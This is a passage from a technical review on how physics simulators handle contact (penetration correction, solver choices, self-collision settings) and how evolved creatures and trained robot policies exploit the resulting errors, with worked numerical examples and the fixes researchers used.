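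A policy could not easily gain energy from this correction by stamping. If the overlap comes from a single step of motion, its depth is at most the arrival speed $v$ times $h$, so the correction sends the foot back at no more than $\beta v$. The floor then behaves like a slightly bouncy one, returning at most 4% of the impact energy when $\beta$ is 0.2 and 64% when it is 0.8, so the robot still loses energy overall. For a net gain, the overlap must form without the robot losing speed. This could happen if a robot starts an episode with its feet in the floor, or if a loaded contact sinks slowly because the solver's sweeps stop early.

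### Split impulse and its limits

Both engines offer a countermeasure called split impulse, which uses two velocities for each body. The one that includes the correction moves the body during the current step, and the one without it carries over to the next step. PhysX does this by running position iterations, which include the Baumgarte term, and then velocity iterations, which solve the same contacts without it. The manual for version 5.5.1 gives defaults of four position iterations and one velocity iteration. In the example above, the foot would move out by 2 mm and have no upward speed afterwards.

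The correction still lifts the robot, and raising 10 kg by 10 mm adds about 1 joule of potential energy, even if the robot has no speed at the end. In principle, if a robot sinks 10 mm at every 20 cm step and the correction lifts it out each time, it gains as much energy on level ground as it would by walking down a 5% slope.

According to the same forum answer, the velocity iterations may not remove all of the corrective velocity, and with too few iterations, the contact forces PhysX reports can still include forces from the correction. A policy that senses contact forces, or is penalized for large ones, would then be training on forces that are partly due to the correction.

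NVIDIA warns that a body's reported velocity does not generally match its change of position between two steps. A reward based on change of position therefore includes any distance the overlap correction moved the robot, while one based on reported velocity mostly excludes it.

### More sweeps, smaller steps, slower separation

The simplest way to reduce leftover error is to run more solver iterations. PhysX treats the iteration counts a user sets as minimums. It divides a scene into islands of bodies that touch or are joined, and each island runs the highest count set for any of its bodies. On a GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Simulation*, the whole scene becomes one island. One object set to 30 iterations therefore raises the count for every robot in the scene. If the same policy is replayed without that object, contacts may be less accurate.

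The newer Temporal Gauss-Seidel solver (TGS) divides the time step into as many substeps as there are position iterations. It sweeps once per substep and then moves the bodies, so the next sweep uses their updated positions. NVIDIA recommends TGS and says it converges better and handles high mass ratios better. An earlier version of the documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers*, also claimed that TGS minimises the energy introduced when correcting penetrations, "depending on solver convergence". The 5.5.1 manual's list of advantages omits this claim.

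According to the manual, TGS often needs no velocity iterations unless the scene has significant geometrical errors before the simulation begins. Robot training can easily produce such errors, because it resets each robot thousands of times, often to a randomised pose, and any reset can leave a foot or a finger inside something. Without velocity iterations, the robot keeps the speed that the solver gave it to correct the overlap.

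TGS does not rule out violent corrections either. *Rigidbody collisions are erratic when using the Temporal Gauss Seidel Physics solver*, a bug report for Unity, a game engine that runs on PhysX, describes cubes flying off a plane "explosively" under TGS. Unity decided not to fix the bug. The report gives no cause, so it shows only that the failure occurs.

The most direct protection is a cap on the depenetration velocity. Unity's *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* states that very large values can make collisions unstable and that values that are too small may fail to separate the bodies. A cap of 0.1 m/s would prevent the launches calculated above, but a 10 mm overlap would then take a tenth of a second to clear. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a walking robot but could be a bad one for a hand, since a finger that has sunk into an object would stay there longer.

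### Which laws each solver breaks

Le Lidec and colleagues wrote their own versions of the main contact solvers on a common code base, so that differences in the results would come from the solvers alone. They checked whether each contact model obeyed the non-penetration rule, Coulomb's limit on friction, and the maximum dissipation principle. The last requires friction on a sliding contact to remove as much energy as it can, so the friction force points directly against the motion.

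| Contact model | Where it appears | What it gives up | Effect on a sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity (LCP) | Bullet, PhysX with PGS | Coulomb's limit and maximum dissipation | Veers off a straight path |
| Cone complementarity (CCP) | MuJoCo, Drake | The non-penetration rule during sliding | Lifts and bounces |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Loses too little energy |
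| Nonlinear complementarity (NCP) | Mostly research solvers | None of the three | Matches theory if the solver converges |

The LCP model limits friction separately along two axes, so a contact that slides diagonally can get up to $\sqrt2$ times the friction it should. In PhysX, the PGS solver treats the two axes separately but the TGS solver combines them, so the table's entry for PhysX does not apply to a scene that uses TGS.

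RaiSim, a simulator known for policies that transferred to real quadrupeds, enforces the non-penetration rule that MuJoCo relaxes, but its friction no longer points directly against the motion. The NCP model keeps all three laws but is hard to solve. The PGS solver sometimes reached its iteration limit before finding a solution, so the simulated contact still broke the laws. Le Lidec and colleagues conclude that every existing method compromises on accuracy, robustness or speed.

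Redundant contacts, which leave the division of the load undetermined, caused a different failure. For a cube resting on four corners, the contact-by-contact solvers converged to opposing friction forces that stretched the cube. In a simpler case, where two contacts sit at the same point, the first one in the sweep takes the whole load and the second takes none. The body moves correctly whichever contact comes first, but the force readings are arbitrary because they depend on that order. Several solvers that handle all the contacts at once avoided the internal stretching forces, although Le Lidec and colleagues have no proof that they always will.

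With soft contacts, redundant contacts can also alter the motion, because each one adds another spring. In *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly*, Vuong and Pham (2023) simulated a box on a slope in MuJoCo, with the slope split into small pieces that could produce up to 512 contacts at once. The simulated box stuck, whereas the real one slid to the bottom. When they scaled the contact stiffnesses to keep their total under a limit, the simulated box closely followed Newton's law.

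They blame excessive contact force, which raised the friction. This explanation is incomplete, because a box in steady contact needs the same total normal force however many contacts share it. Perhaps new contacts pushed too hard as the box moved onto them. Whatever the cause, how a designer divides a shape for collision detection can determine whether an object slides.

### Why the framework's name no longer fixes the physics

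Since version 5.1, PhysX has offered compliant contacts, which replace the velocity rule with a spring and damper at each contact point. NVIDIA says they work best when the number and position of the contact points change little between steps, which fits what Vuong and Pham found in MuJoCo. An optional flag makes the spring's effect independent of mass, much as in MuJoCo, and the user can then tune it through a time constant $T$. A body resting on one such contact sinks by $gT^2/4\pi^2$. With $T$ = 0.02 s, it sinks 0.1 mm, compared with 0.37 mm in MuJoCo at its default time constant, also 0.02 s. The two engines define the time constant differently, so the same value produces different contact behavior in each.

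Isaac Lab also lets users choose the physics engine, which it takes as an argument. Its documentation shows the PhysX settings imported from a separate package and passed to the simulation as one option. Another option is Newton, a newer engine that offers several solvers through one interface, including MuJoCo Warp, which uses soft contacts.

So far this choice affects few published results on robot hands. Of the 113 methods Abuelsamen surveyed, none from before 2025 uses Isaac Lab or its companion Isaac Sim. Three from 2025 do, while nine use the older Isaac Gym. In the part of 2026 he covered, four use Isaac Lab or Isaac Sim and two use Isaac Gym.

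Reproducing a contact may require knowing the engine version as well as the engine and solver. NVIDIA's *Migrating From PhysX SDK 5.2 to 5.3* explains that before 5.3, TGS silently converted any velocity iterations beyond the fourth into position iterations. A setup that requested ten of each ran sixteen position iterations and four velocity iterations, but under 5.3 it runs ten of each.

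## Which gaits draw force from sinking into the ground?

The best accounts of such gaits come from experiments in simulated evolution and date back to the 1990s. In simulated evolution, a program generates a population of random creatures, scores each one in a physics simulator and fills the next generation with altered copies of the high scorers. The score, called fitness, plays the same role as the return in reinforcement learning.

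### Creatures that the simulator threw

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. He scored land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the first winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would fall the same way, so these creatures exploited the scoring rule rather than the contact model. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

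The jumping creatures did exploit contact, but it was between two of their own body parts, so the floor played no role in the height they gained. When a creature struck the corners of the two parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues do not give the fitness measure for jumping, but any measure of height would have rewarded the error. They also don't say how Sims noticed it or what he changed, only that after he patched such bugs the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics.

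The floor did play a role in a later project on soft robots. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) built robots from small cubes of hard and soft material. Some cubes acted as muscles, swelling and shrinking by 20% at a fixed rhythm. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each run bred 30 robots at a time for 1,000 generations.

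The physics error came from how the simulator chose its time step. To save computation, it used short steps for robots with many cubes and long steps for robots with few. According to Lehman and colleagues, some robots evolved to have only a few cubes, so the simulator gave them long steps. Their lowest cubes passed into the floor between collision checks, and the simulator pushed them back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers fixed this by increasing damping at ground contacts, raising the minimum body size and changing the rule for the time step. Lehman and colleagues do not explain in the anecdote how the researchers noticed the problem.

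The 2013 paper does not mention the exploit. It describes a gait called Jitter, in which a robot pushes itself forward by bouncing its rear up and down, but does not link this gait to floor penetration. Soft muscle bouncing on a correctly simulated floor could look much the same.

### One stride, step by step

In this invented example, a 100 g robot hops on a floor that acts as a spring with a stiffness of 2,250 N/m, and the simulator uses 10 ms steps. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore damping, and we ignore gravity while the foot touches the floor. The mechanism is the same as in the soft-robot anecdote.

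The robot lands at 0.4 m/s with 0.008 joules of kinetic energy, which its muscles supplied. As in the earlier bounce example, its foot is exactly at the surface when a time step begins, so it meets no force during that step and ends it 4 mm deep, still moving at 0.4 m/s.

The simulation adds energy during this step that the robot did not supply. Compressing a real spring of that stiffness by 4 mm takes 0.018 joules, more than twice the energy the robot had, so a real spring would have stopped the robot after 2.7 mm.

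In the next step, the floor pushes with 9 N for 10 ms, and the robot leaves the floor at 0.5 m/s with 56% more energy than it had on arrival. It rises 13 mm and stays in the air for a tenth of a second. Lehman and colleagues do not explain how an upward push became forward travel, but friction may be the reason. The muscles could swing the foot forward in the air, then drive it backward while the floor presses hard on it and friction is strong.

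The robot gains speed again on the next landing if its foot meets the surface at the same point in a time step. Muscles with a fixed rhythm make this timing easier to repeat. If the timing were random, the robot would leave the surface at 0.8 to 1.25 times its arrival speed, and on average only about 2.5% faster.

The repairs are consistent with this explanation. With a 1 ms time step, an undamped bounce on the same floor could add at most 0.6% to the robot's energy. A minimum body size prevents evolution from bringing back long time steps by shrinking the robot. Damping that removed 36% of the energy at each landing would cancel the gain in the example.

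Some exploits are violent enough to detect easily. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on a commercial engine that used Baumgarte correction and, in most runs, 50 ms time steps. Some creatures evolved movements too forceful for the engine to resolve, and their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature, checked for extreme speeds, and stopped simulating any creature that failed either test. They attribute the explosions to large forces and a long time step, but don't specifically blame contact with the floor. Their checks would probably miss the hopping robot above, which gains a few thousandths of a joule at a time.

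### A trained policy that used the floor as a trampoline

Few first-hand accounts describe a trained policy doing anything similar. In the clearest, *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024) wrote their own simulator rather than using MuJoCo, Bullet or PhysX. They built it on Warp, a framework for GPU programs, and trained a four-legged robot with 12 joints to move forward at 1 m/s. Smaller parts of the reward were for keeping the trunk level and at a height of 0.45 m.

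The training algorithm used derivatives from the simulator, which show how a small change in the motor commands would change the reward. The method works best when contact forces change smoothly, which makes penalty contact attractive.

Schwarke and colleagues compared contact models and found that penalty contact produced both the highest reward and the deepest penetration. The policies bounced across the floor as if on a trampoline, and the researchers attribute the extra reward to the bouncing. When they ran one of these policies on a hard floor, the robot fell after a few time steps.

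Policies trained on another softened contact, in which the force switches on gradually around the surface, still walked when moved to the hard floor, so changing the contact model was not enough to make a robot fall. A fall on a different floor is weak evidence by itself, but together with this comparison, the bouncing and the higher reward, it makes a good case for a contact exploit. However, Schwarke and colleagues did not measure how much energy the floor returned and ran no policy on a physical robot.

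We can estimate how much energy the floor returns from Schwarke and colleagues' settings. Each contact had a stiffness of 12,000 and a damping of 3, presumably in standard units, and the damper acted only while the foot was sinking. If a robot of, say, 12 kg lands on all four feet, this floor returns about 97% of the landing energy, while MuJoCo's default contact returns less than 2%. A policy trained on MuJoCo's defaults would therefore get almost no bounce from the floor unless the user lowered the damping. Schwarke and colleagues could not simply stiffen their floor, because the derivatives then grew uncontrollably.

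### Hints from the common engines

For legged policies trained in MuJoCo, Bullet or PhysX, the evidence is more indirect. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) describes a humanoid trained in Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX. Its reward includes two penalties "to discourage exploiting simulator physics". One term, probably one of those two, penalises the speed of a foot that is touching the ground. Its weight is −100, compared with 1 for matching the foot contacts of the reference motion. It would suppress feet that vibrate or slide against the floor. The penalty shows what the designers wanted to prevent, but they may have added it as a precaution.

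Researchers probably underreport such cases. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix the bug and move on, and the soft-robot exploit was published only because someone later asked for anecdotes.

Still, changes in contact modeling give reason to expect few gaits that use the floor as a trampoline in recent work. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes a shift from spring-and-damper floors to rigid contact models, which avoid the numerical trouble that stiff springs cause. (The review counts MuJoCo among the rigid ones, although its contacts are soft.) For example, the influential *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) trained policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal with a hard contact solver, then ran them on the physical robot.

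A rigid floor stores no energy, so a policy can gain only from the way the simulator corrects overlap. As the Baumgarte example showed, stamping does not help, but starting an episode with the feet inside the floor can launch the robot once. One hop adds little to a reward based on average speed over 20 seconds. If the reward is the greatest height reached, as it might be in a jumping task, the same hop could determine the score.

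### A soft floor that overstated speed

A badly chosen simulated floor can make a gait look too fast even if no policy has learned to exploit it. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand*, Brown, Treers and Daltorio (2026) walked a 4 kg six-legged robot through a sandbox, then ran the same motor commands on a simulated copy in MuJoCo. They tried several simulated floors, including MuJoCo's ordinary contact model, softened until the motion looked like the real robot's.

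To soften the contact, they lowered the impedance at the surface from 0.9 to 0.01 and the final impedance from 0.95 to 0.5, and spread the transition between the two over 80 mm of depth instead of 1 mm. According to MuJoCo's contact formulas, a rigid body standing on three such contacts would sink roughly 25 mm, compared with about 0.1 mm at the default settings.

This floor could reproduce how deep the feet sank, but the simulated robot walked too fast. Brown and colleagues show the speeds only in a graph. Of their MuJoCo floors, a rigid one with a friction coefficient of just 0.008 came closest to the real robot's speed, but the feet did not sink into it. They give its speed error as 2.94 mm/s, or 4.76%. These figures imply that the real robot walked at about 62 mm/s.

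The soft floor fails because it gets the sideways forces wrong. MuJoCo limits the sideways force on a foot to a fraction of the normal force. Sand resists a buried leg in every direction, and the resistance grows with depth and with the area pushing through the sand. Brown and colleagues replaced MuJoCo's contact model with a force model based on this behavior, using a separately measured value for the sand's resistance. The simulated robot's distance over five steps was then within 7% of the real robot's.

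This is a modelling error rather than a learned exploit, since the gait was fixed in advance and no reward was involved. A policy trained on the softened floor might learn to take advantage of the error, but nobody has reported training one.

### The same gait under different solvers

Le Lidec and colleagues ran the flat-ground test mentioned earlier with a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, and a friction coefficient of 0.9. The choice of contact model hardly affected walking speed in that test. On slippery ground with a coefficient of 0.3 and bumps of about 10 cm, the robot's speed under MuJoCo's convex model and under RaiSim's model soon diverged from its speed under the exact contact laws. The solver for the exact laws sometimes ran out of iterations on this terrain, so the reference was also imperfect.

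The flat-ground result is reassuring about ordinary gaits but is weaker evidence about trained policies. Solo-12 used model predictive control, which recalculates the robot's motion many times a second from its current state and so corrects small errors. Its gait was not trained to score well in a particular simulator. The trampoline policies were trained, and they learned to bounce on flat ground.

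### Why walking tolerates more error than grasping

The contact models differ mainly in how they treat sliding, and feet mostly stick on flat, grippy ground. If a foot stays still and needs friction well below the limit, each model can supply that friction without violating any contact law. This is why Le Lidec and colleagues saw so little difference between the models on the flat floor.

In steady walking, the average vertical force from the ground must equal the robot's weight under any contact model, or the robot would gain upward or downward speed with every stride. The force of a grasp has no such constraint. Two fingers can squeeze a cup with 5 N or 50 N without moving it, and the friction available to hold it up depends on how hard they squeeze. If the simulator gets the squeezing force wrong, a cup that should fall may stay in the hand.

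The overlap is also small relative to a leg. In MuJoCo's default contact, a standing body sinks about 0.4 mm, or roughly 0.1% of the length of a 30 cm leg. The two fingers in the earlier example each sank 4 mm into a light object, a combined 16% of its width if the object is 5 cm wide. A walking robot also lifts each foot after a fraction of a second, so slow creep at the contact doesn't build up, whereas a hand may have to hold an object for the whole task.

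Errors in the contact model matter more for running and jumping than for walking because feet sink much deeper into the ground on a hard landing. The Atlas drop test showed overlaps of tens of millimetres.

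## What happens when a robot's limbs can pass through each other?

With self-collision switched off, one leg can swing straight through the other, and no choice of time step or contact stiffness will stop it.

### Why designers switch it off

Checking for self-collision takes computing time. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a model with $n$ collision shapes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could touch. A humanoid with 30 shapes has 435 such pairs, and only 30 between the robot and the floor. Simulators discard most pairs with a quick test for whether the two parts are near each other, but a robot's limbs are often close together, and training repeats the work for thousands of robots.

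A bigger problem is that the collision shapes often overlap before the robot moves. MuJoCo, for example, normally replaces each detailed mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses the part. If one part sits in a hollow of the next, their hulls overlap in every pose, and with self-collision on, the solver keeps pushing apart two parts that the joints hold together. NVIDIA's *Tutorial 4*, on setting up a robot hand, warns that a hand with overlapping collision shapes can shake, jump or fly apart. In the forum thread *API to check collision (self-collision)*, a user describes losing control of an imported robot whenever self-collision was on. The user left it off, and the robot's arm could then go through its body.

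MuJoCo and PhysX reduce the problem by ignoring contact between two parts that share a joint, but this isn't always enough. A humanoid hip often has three joints within a few centimetres, with two small parts between the pelvis and the thigh. The thigh's shape can still overlap the pelvis, and this rule doesn't exclude that contact because the two don't share a joint.

*PiHand* (2026), a method for training simulated hands to handle objects using recorded human motion, switches off contact between parts of the hand for a different reason. Isaac Gym reports the total contact force on each part of the hand but not what is pressing on it. *PiHand* uses these forces to detect which parts are touching something outside the hand, and with contact inside the hand switched off, any remaining force must come from outside.

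### How each engine sets it

MuJoCo gives every shape two integers, `contype` and `conaffinity`, and treats each as a row of on-off bits. Shapes 1 and 2 can collide only if this expression is not zero:

`(contype1 & conaffinity2) || (contype2 & conaffinity1)`

The `&` keeps the bits that both numbers have switched on, and `||` means "or". All four values are 1 by default, so any two shapes pass this test unless a user changes the values. Users can also exclude a pair of bodies by name. They can also list a pair of shapes explicitly, and that pair then bypasses both the bit masks and the rule about shared joints.

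PhysX has a single setting that disables collisions between all of a robot's links. According to NVIDIA's *PxArticulationFlag*, links that share a joint never collide, whatever the setting. Robot files can also include a collision setting for each joint, but NVIDIA says PhysX cannot apply it to joints inside a robot modeled as an articulation. Bullet's Python interface, PyBullet, leaves self-collision off unless the user passes a flag when loading the robot.

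| Software | Setting | Self-collision is off when |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | `contype` and `conaffinity` | The expression above is zero for the robot's own parts |
| PyBullet | `URDF_USE_SELF_COLLISION` | The flag is absent, as it is by default |
| PhysX | `eDISABLE_SELF_COLLISION` | The flag is present |
| Isaac Gym | Last argument of `create_actor` in the Franka example | The value is 1 |
| LeggedGym-Ex | `self_collisions` | The value is 1 |
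| Isaac Lab | `enabled_self_collisions` | The value is False |

The self-collision settings that ship with training code vary. In Isaac Lab, a training script can set the value to `None`, which keeps whatever the robot's own file specifies, according to *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg*. Someone reading only the script then can't tell whether the limbs collide. LeggedGym-Ex, a training package for legged robots, has self-collision on by default, but its `self_collisions` setting is easy to misread because its *legged robot config* defines 0 as enabled and 1 as disabled. The older Isaac Gym uses the same convention. In the thread *How to enforce self-collisions with Franka?*, a user noticed that the simulator wasn't enforcing self-collisions in Isaac Gym's example for the Franka robot arm, which passed a 1. Changing the value to 0 restored them.

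Setting the self-collision flag correctly may not be enough to stop limbs from passing through each other. In *Shadow Hand model self collisions*, jcollins reported that the fingers of a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand common in research, passed into each other even with self-collision enabled. The surest check is to drive two limbs together in the simulator and see whether they stop.

### A worked example

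The planar walker, a standard benchmark robot from DeepMind's Control Suite, has a torso and two legs and moves only in a vertical plane. (The better-known Walker2d in Gymnasium is similar but uses a different model file.) In the Hugging Face copy of the walker's model file, every part of the robot has `contype` 1 and `conaffinity` 0, while the floor has 1 for both.

For a foot and the floor, the rule gives `(1 & 1) || (1 & 0)`, which is 1, so they can collide. For the left foot and the right foot, it gives `(1 & 0) || (1 & 0)`, which is 0, so MuJoCo never checks them for contact. The robot has seven parts, which form 21 pairs. Six of those pairs share a joint, and MuJoCo would skip them anyway. The masks remove the other 15, so only the seven pairs between the robot's parts and the floor remain.

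The masks make almost no difference to this robot's gait, however. The legs hang 10 cm apart and can't move sideways. The thighs and feet have a radius of 5 cm, so they would at most graze each other in passing, and the thinner shins clear each other by 2 cm. A real robot of this shape could walk the same way, although the legs seem to pass through each other in a video taken from the side. If both legs hung from the middle of the torso, an ordinary stride would require one leg to pass through the other, which the same masks would allow.

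The Hugging Face copy of the cheetah, another planar robot from the same suite, sets both masks to 1, so its front and back legs can collide with each other.

### What a policy could gain

The advantage is easiest to see when a robot has to catch itself. Suppose a humanoid is standing on its left foot, with its right foot in the air 20 cm to the right, when something pushes it to the left. To stay up, it must put the right foot down 10 cm to the left of the standing foot.

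With self-collision off, a simulated robot can move its right foot 30 cm in a straight line through its standing leg. A real robot has to move the foot around the leg, and if each foot is 20 cm long and 10 cm wide and the moving foot stays low, the shortest route is about 62 cm. To land within 0.3 seconds, the real foot must average 2.1 m/s, compared with 1 m/s in the simulation. The simulated robot can therefore survive pushes that would topple the real one, and a reward for staying upright makes this physically impossible step more likely.

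A robot gains less from this in ordinary walking. A two-legged robot shifts its weight sideways over each foot as it steps, and the closer together its feet land, the less it has to shift. If the feet can pass through each other, they can land on a single line, or even stand on the same spot, without either leg swinging around the other. An arm that can pass through the torso can also swing further across the body to counter the twisting of the hips.

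Any of these would be a contact exploit if the policy's reward depended on it, but seeing crossed legs in a video isn't enough to tell whether it did.

### What happened when the limbs could touch

*Zero-Shot Retargeting of Learned Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (2022) reports a failure of this kind on hardware. The researchers used a separate controller to reproduce motions from policies trained for two four-legged robots, A1 and Laikago, on a third, the Mini Cheetah. During one turning motion, the real robot's front legs crossed and collided. The collision had not appeared in simulation because self-collision was off. The researchers skipped the first circle of the turn and ran the rest, and wrote that it would be better for the controller to account for self-collision.

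The simulation clearly hid a failure, but this doesn't show that the policy learned a contact exploit. The turning policy was trained on A1, whose legs might have cleared each other in the same motion, and the researchers did not test whether crossing the legs earned it any reward.

*Learning to Transfer In-Hand Manipulations Using a Greedy Shape Curriculum* (2023) trained a simulated hand to turn and move objects of new shapes by imitating an existing manipulation. With self-collision on, the simulation was so fragile that episodes kept ending early and training hardly ever succeeded. The researchers therefore trained with self-collision off, and in some of the resulting animations the fingers sank into each other. When they trained a successful policy further with self-collision on, the overlap disappeared.

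The finished behaviour probably didn't need the overlap, since the refined hand could manage without it. The overlap may still have helped the policy learn, because fingers that pass through each other can't block each other on the way to a good grip.

Overlap can also come from the motion a designer gives the policy to copy. In *cuRoboV2* (2026), researchers compared four programs that convert recorded motion into motion for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained policies to imitate 20 seconds of running and 30 seconds of crawling, repeating each training run with five random seeds. Running rarely brings the limbs together, and policies trained with three of the four programs stayed up more than 99.7% of the time without a reset.

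Crawling requires the limbs to cross. Some converted motions contained impossible poses, and the imitation reward pushed the policies toward states where the robot collided with itself or sank into the ground, which triggered resets. Turning on collision checks in one converter, mink, made the results much more consistent between runs. The policies in this experiment lost reward by copying the overlap, but they would have earned reward for it under the same imitation reward if self-collision had been off and overlap had not triggered resets.

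### Two hands and two arms

A two-armed robot's hands can also pass through each other. PianoMime, a project that trains a pair of simulated hands to play the piano, includes a flag that turns off collisions between them. A policy trained with collisions off could use one hand to press keys underneath the other, though the flag's existence doesn't show that any policy has done this.

According to Abuelsamen, DexMimicGen, which generates new demonstrations for two-armed robots from a few human ones, doesn't handle collisions between the arms. This is a gap in its motion planning, not necessarily in the simulated physics. If the simulator computes contact between the arms, a demonstration in which they block each other will probably fail. If it doesn't, the same motions can count as a success, and a policy trained on them will learn to move one arm through the other.

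Other systems account for these collisions. Abuelsamen reports that DyDexHandover, which trains two hands to pass objects, resets the episode whenever the robot collides with itself. Bunny-VisionPro, which lets a person control two robot arms remotely, approximates the arms with spheres and penalises motions that bring them too close. This raises the time to compute each motion from 0.74 to 7.85 ms, which still allows about 127 updates per second. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of spheres. NVIDIA's *Robot Self-Collision* describes models with 20 or more spheres for each part, so each pair of parts needs at least 400 distance checks.

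### What the repairs miss

Simpler collision shapes can remove the overlap at the joints, so self-collision can stay on. Capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, are a common choice because checking them for collisions takes little compute. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) used simplified collision shapes to train a humanoid on motions in which more than its feet touch the ground, and then ran the policy successfully on the real robot. But the simulator can't detect collisions with parts that stick out of the simplified shape, such as a cable or a motor housing.

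A designer can also keep self-collision on and exclude only the pairs that cause trouble. NVIDIA's *Robot Self-Collision Detector* lists the pairs of parts that overlap, with a checkbox for each pair that PhysX should ignore. But the exclusion applies in every pose. If the upper arm slightly overlaps the torso at rest and the designer ticks that pair, the arm can swing all the way through the torso. Shrinking one of the shapes would fix the overlap and still let the arm and torso collide.

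Disabling self-collision entirely is sometimes reasonable. In the forum thread *Isaac sim caster physics setting*, a user's wheeled robot had castors that always overlapped its platform, and the advice was to do just that. A simple wheeled platform has few parts that could hit each other, unlike a humanoid.

Rewards for foot spacing don't require collision checks. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) deliberately uses very few reward terms, but they include penalties that encourage parallel feet and discourage foot crossing. Its policies ran on physical robots. A policy may still cross its feet if doing so earns more reward elsewhere than the penalty subtracts.

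Motion planners can make the same idea a strict rule. *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020) keeps the left foot at least a set distance to the left of the right foot, because full self-collision constraints would slow the solver. The rule covers only the feet, and it forbids crossing steps that a real robot could make safely, including the one the pushed humanoid needed. *Dynamic Complementarity Conditions and Whole-Body Trajectory Optimization for Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2022) uses the same rule and also limits the height difference between the feet, because a large leg swing could bring a thigh into an arm.

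Ending the episode when the robot touches itself is stricter than giving a small penalty. *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021) used this approach, with a large negative reward for any self-collision, because the robot had to turn its feet aggressively and could easily bring its legs together. The researchers also put invisible spheres around the feet to keep them further from the legs and from each other. The spheres did not collide with the robot's base, so they added no margin there.

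*PiHand* ends episodes in a similar way even though it computes no contact within the hand. It treats each finger as a cylinder 1 cm in diameter and ends the episode when two cylinders overlap. This check takes little compute but can miss shallow overlap. If the simulated fingers are 1.6 cm thick, for example, two parallel fingers can overlap by up to 6 mm before the episode ends.

Termination also treats a harmless touch, such as an arm brushing a thigh, as a failure. If a half-trained policy makes the robot touch itself constantly, most episodes end before the policy can learn much. Adding self-collision only after the policy has learned the task, as the hand project did, avoids these early endings. But if the policy's success depends on overlapping limbs, it may have to relearn the task from the beginning.

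## How do simulated hands hold objects by sinking into them?

Even when a simulator computes contact between a hand and an object, the fingers can sink into the object and hold it in ways that real fingers can't.

### Why a grasp invites overlap

A hand may touch an object at ten points and, unlike a walking robot, keep pressing at all of them for the whole task. These contacts are also usually close to slipping. As with the cube resting on four corners, solvers that handle one contact at a time can then add false forces, which jam the object between the fingers. Abuelsamen notes that these forces disappear only once the object slides.

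The object is also usually much lighter than the hand. This slows those solvers down and, with MuJoCo's default settings, lets the fingers sink deeper into the object (about 4 mm each in the earlier example).

Simulated fingers can be very strong. A controller typically acts like a spring that pulls each joint toward a target angle. To squeeze an object, the policy sets target angles that would put the fingers inside it. The fingers keep pushing until they reach those angles, so they sink into the object if the contact is soft. *Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands* (Shao and Xiao, 2024) sets the stiffness of this spring to 1,000, presumably in newton-metres per radian. A joint stopped half a degree short of its target would then push with almost 9 N·m, or about 170 N at a fingertip 5 cm away, unless the hand model caps the torque.

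The solver uses simplified collision shapes, which can differ from the shapes in the video. If a mug's collision shape is a single convex hull, the hull fills the gap inside the handle, so a finger through the handle looks fine in the video but is deep inside the hull. If the collision shape is smaller than the drawn one, a finger can appear to sink into an object that it only touches.

### How sunken fingers cage an object

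When two real fingertips pinch a box by its vertical sides, friction holds it up. The fingertips push horizontally, so without friction the box would fall no matter how hard they squeezed.

A finger inside the box can hold it up without friction, because the simulator generally pushes overlapping shapes apart along the shortest way out. Suppose a round fingertip, 16 mm thick, is centred on the height of the box's bottom edge, so it would have to move 8 mm down to clear the box. While it is less than 8 mm deep, the shortest way out is sideways, the way it came in. Beyond that depth, the shortest way out is down, so the solver pushes the finger down and the box up, as if the box were resting on the finger. A second finger that sinks in equally far at the top edge pushes the box down, and together the two clamp it vertically.

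An object built from several collision pieces can trap a finger more firmly. Suppose two fingers have sunk into a 50 g block, each between an upper piece and a lower piece, and each of the four contacts acts as a spring of stiffness 2,500 N/m. If the block drops by 0.05 mm, the fingers push harder on the pieces above them and less hard on the pieces below. Together, these changes add 0.5 N of upward force, which supports the block's weight.

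Researchers who generate grasps for robot hands have guarded against this. *Dexonomy* (2025) tests each grasp by pushing a 100 g object in six directions in MuJoCo, and counts the grasp as a failure if the overlap exceeds 1 cm, because that much overlap may stop the object from moving at all. Overlap can also make a trapped object shoot out of the hand if the forces on it don't balance, like the can that flew out of the basket.

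### A simulated hand holding a capsule

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov tested how well physics engines could simulate a grasp. They simulated an arm and hand with 35 joints, modelled on the Shadow Hand, and closed the fingers around a capsule. A spring with a stiffness of 0.4 N·m/rad pulled each finger joint toward a clenched fist. The arm then swung around. They repeated the simulation with time steps from 1/64 ms to 32 ms, doubling each time, and recorded the longest step at which the capsule was still in the hand at the end.

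| Engine | Longest usable time step | Control of the finger joints |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms | Built in, with implicit damping |
| PhysX | 2 ms | Built in |
| ODE | 1/4 ms | Written for the test |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms | Written for the test, with explicit damping |

MuJoCo's longest usable step was 512 times Bullet's. Because each step size tested was double the last, the true ratio could be from about 250 to 1,000. A fifth engine, Havok, had no working joint controller and was not part of this test.

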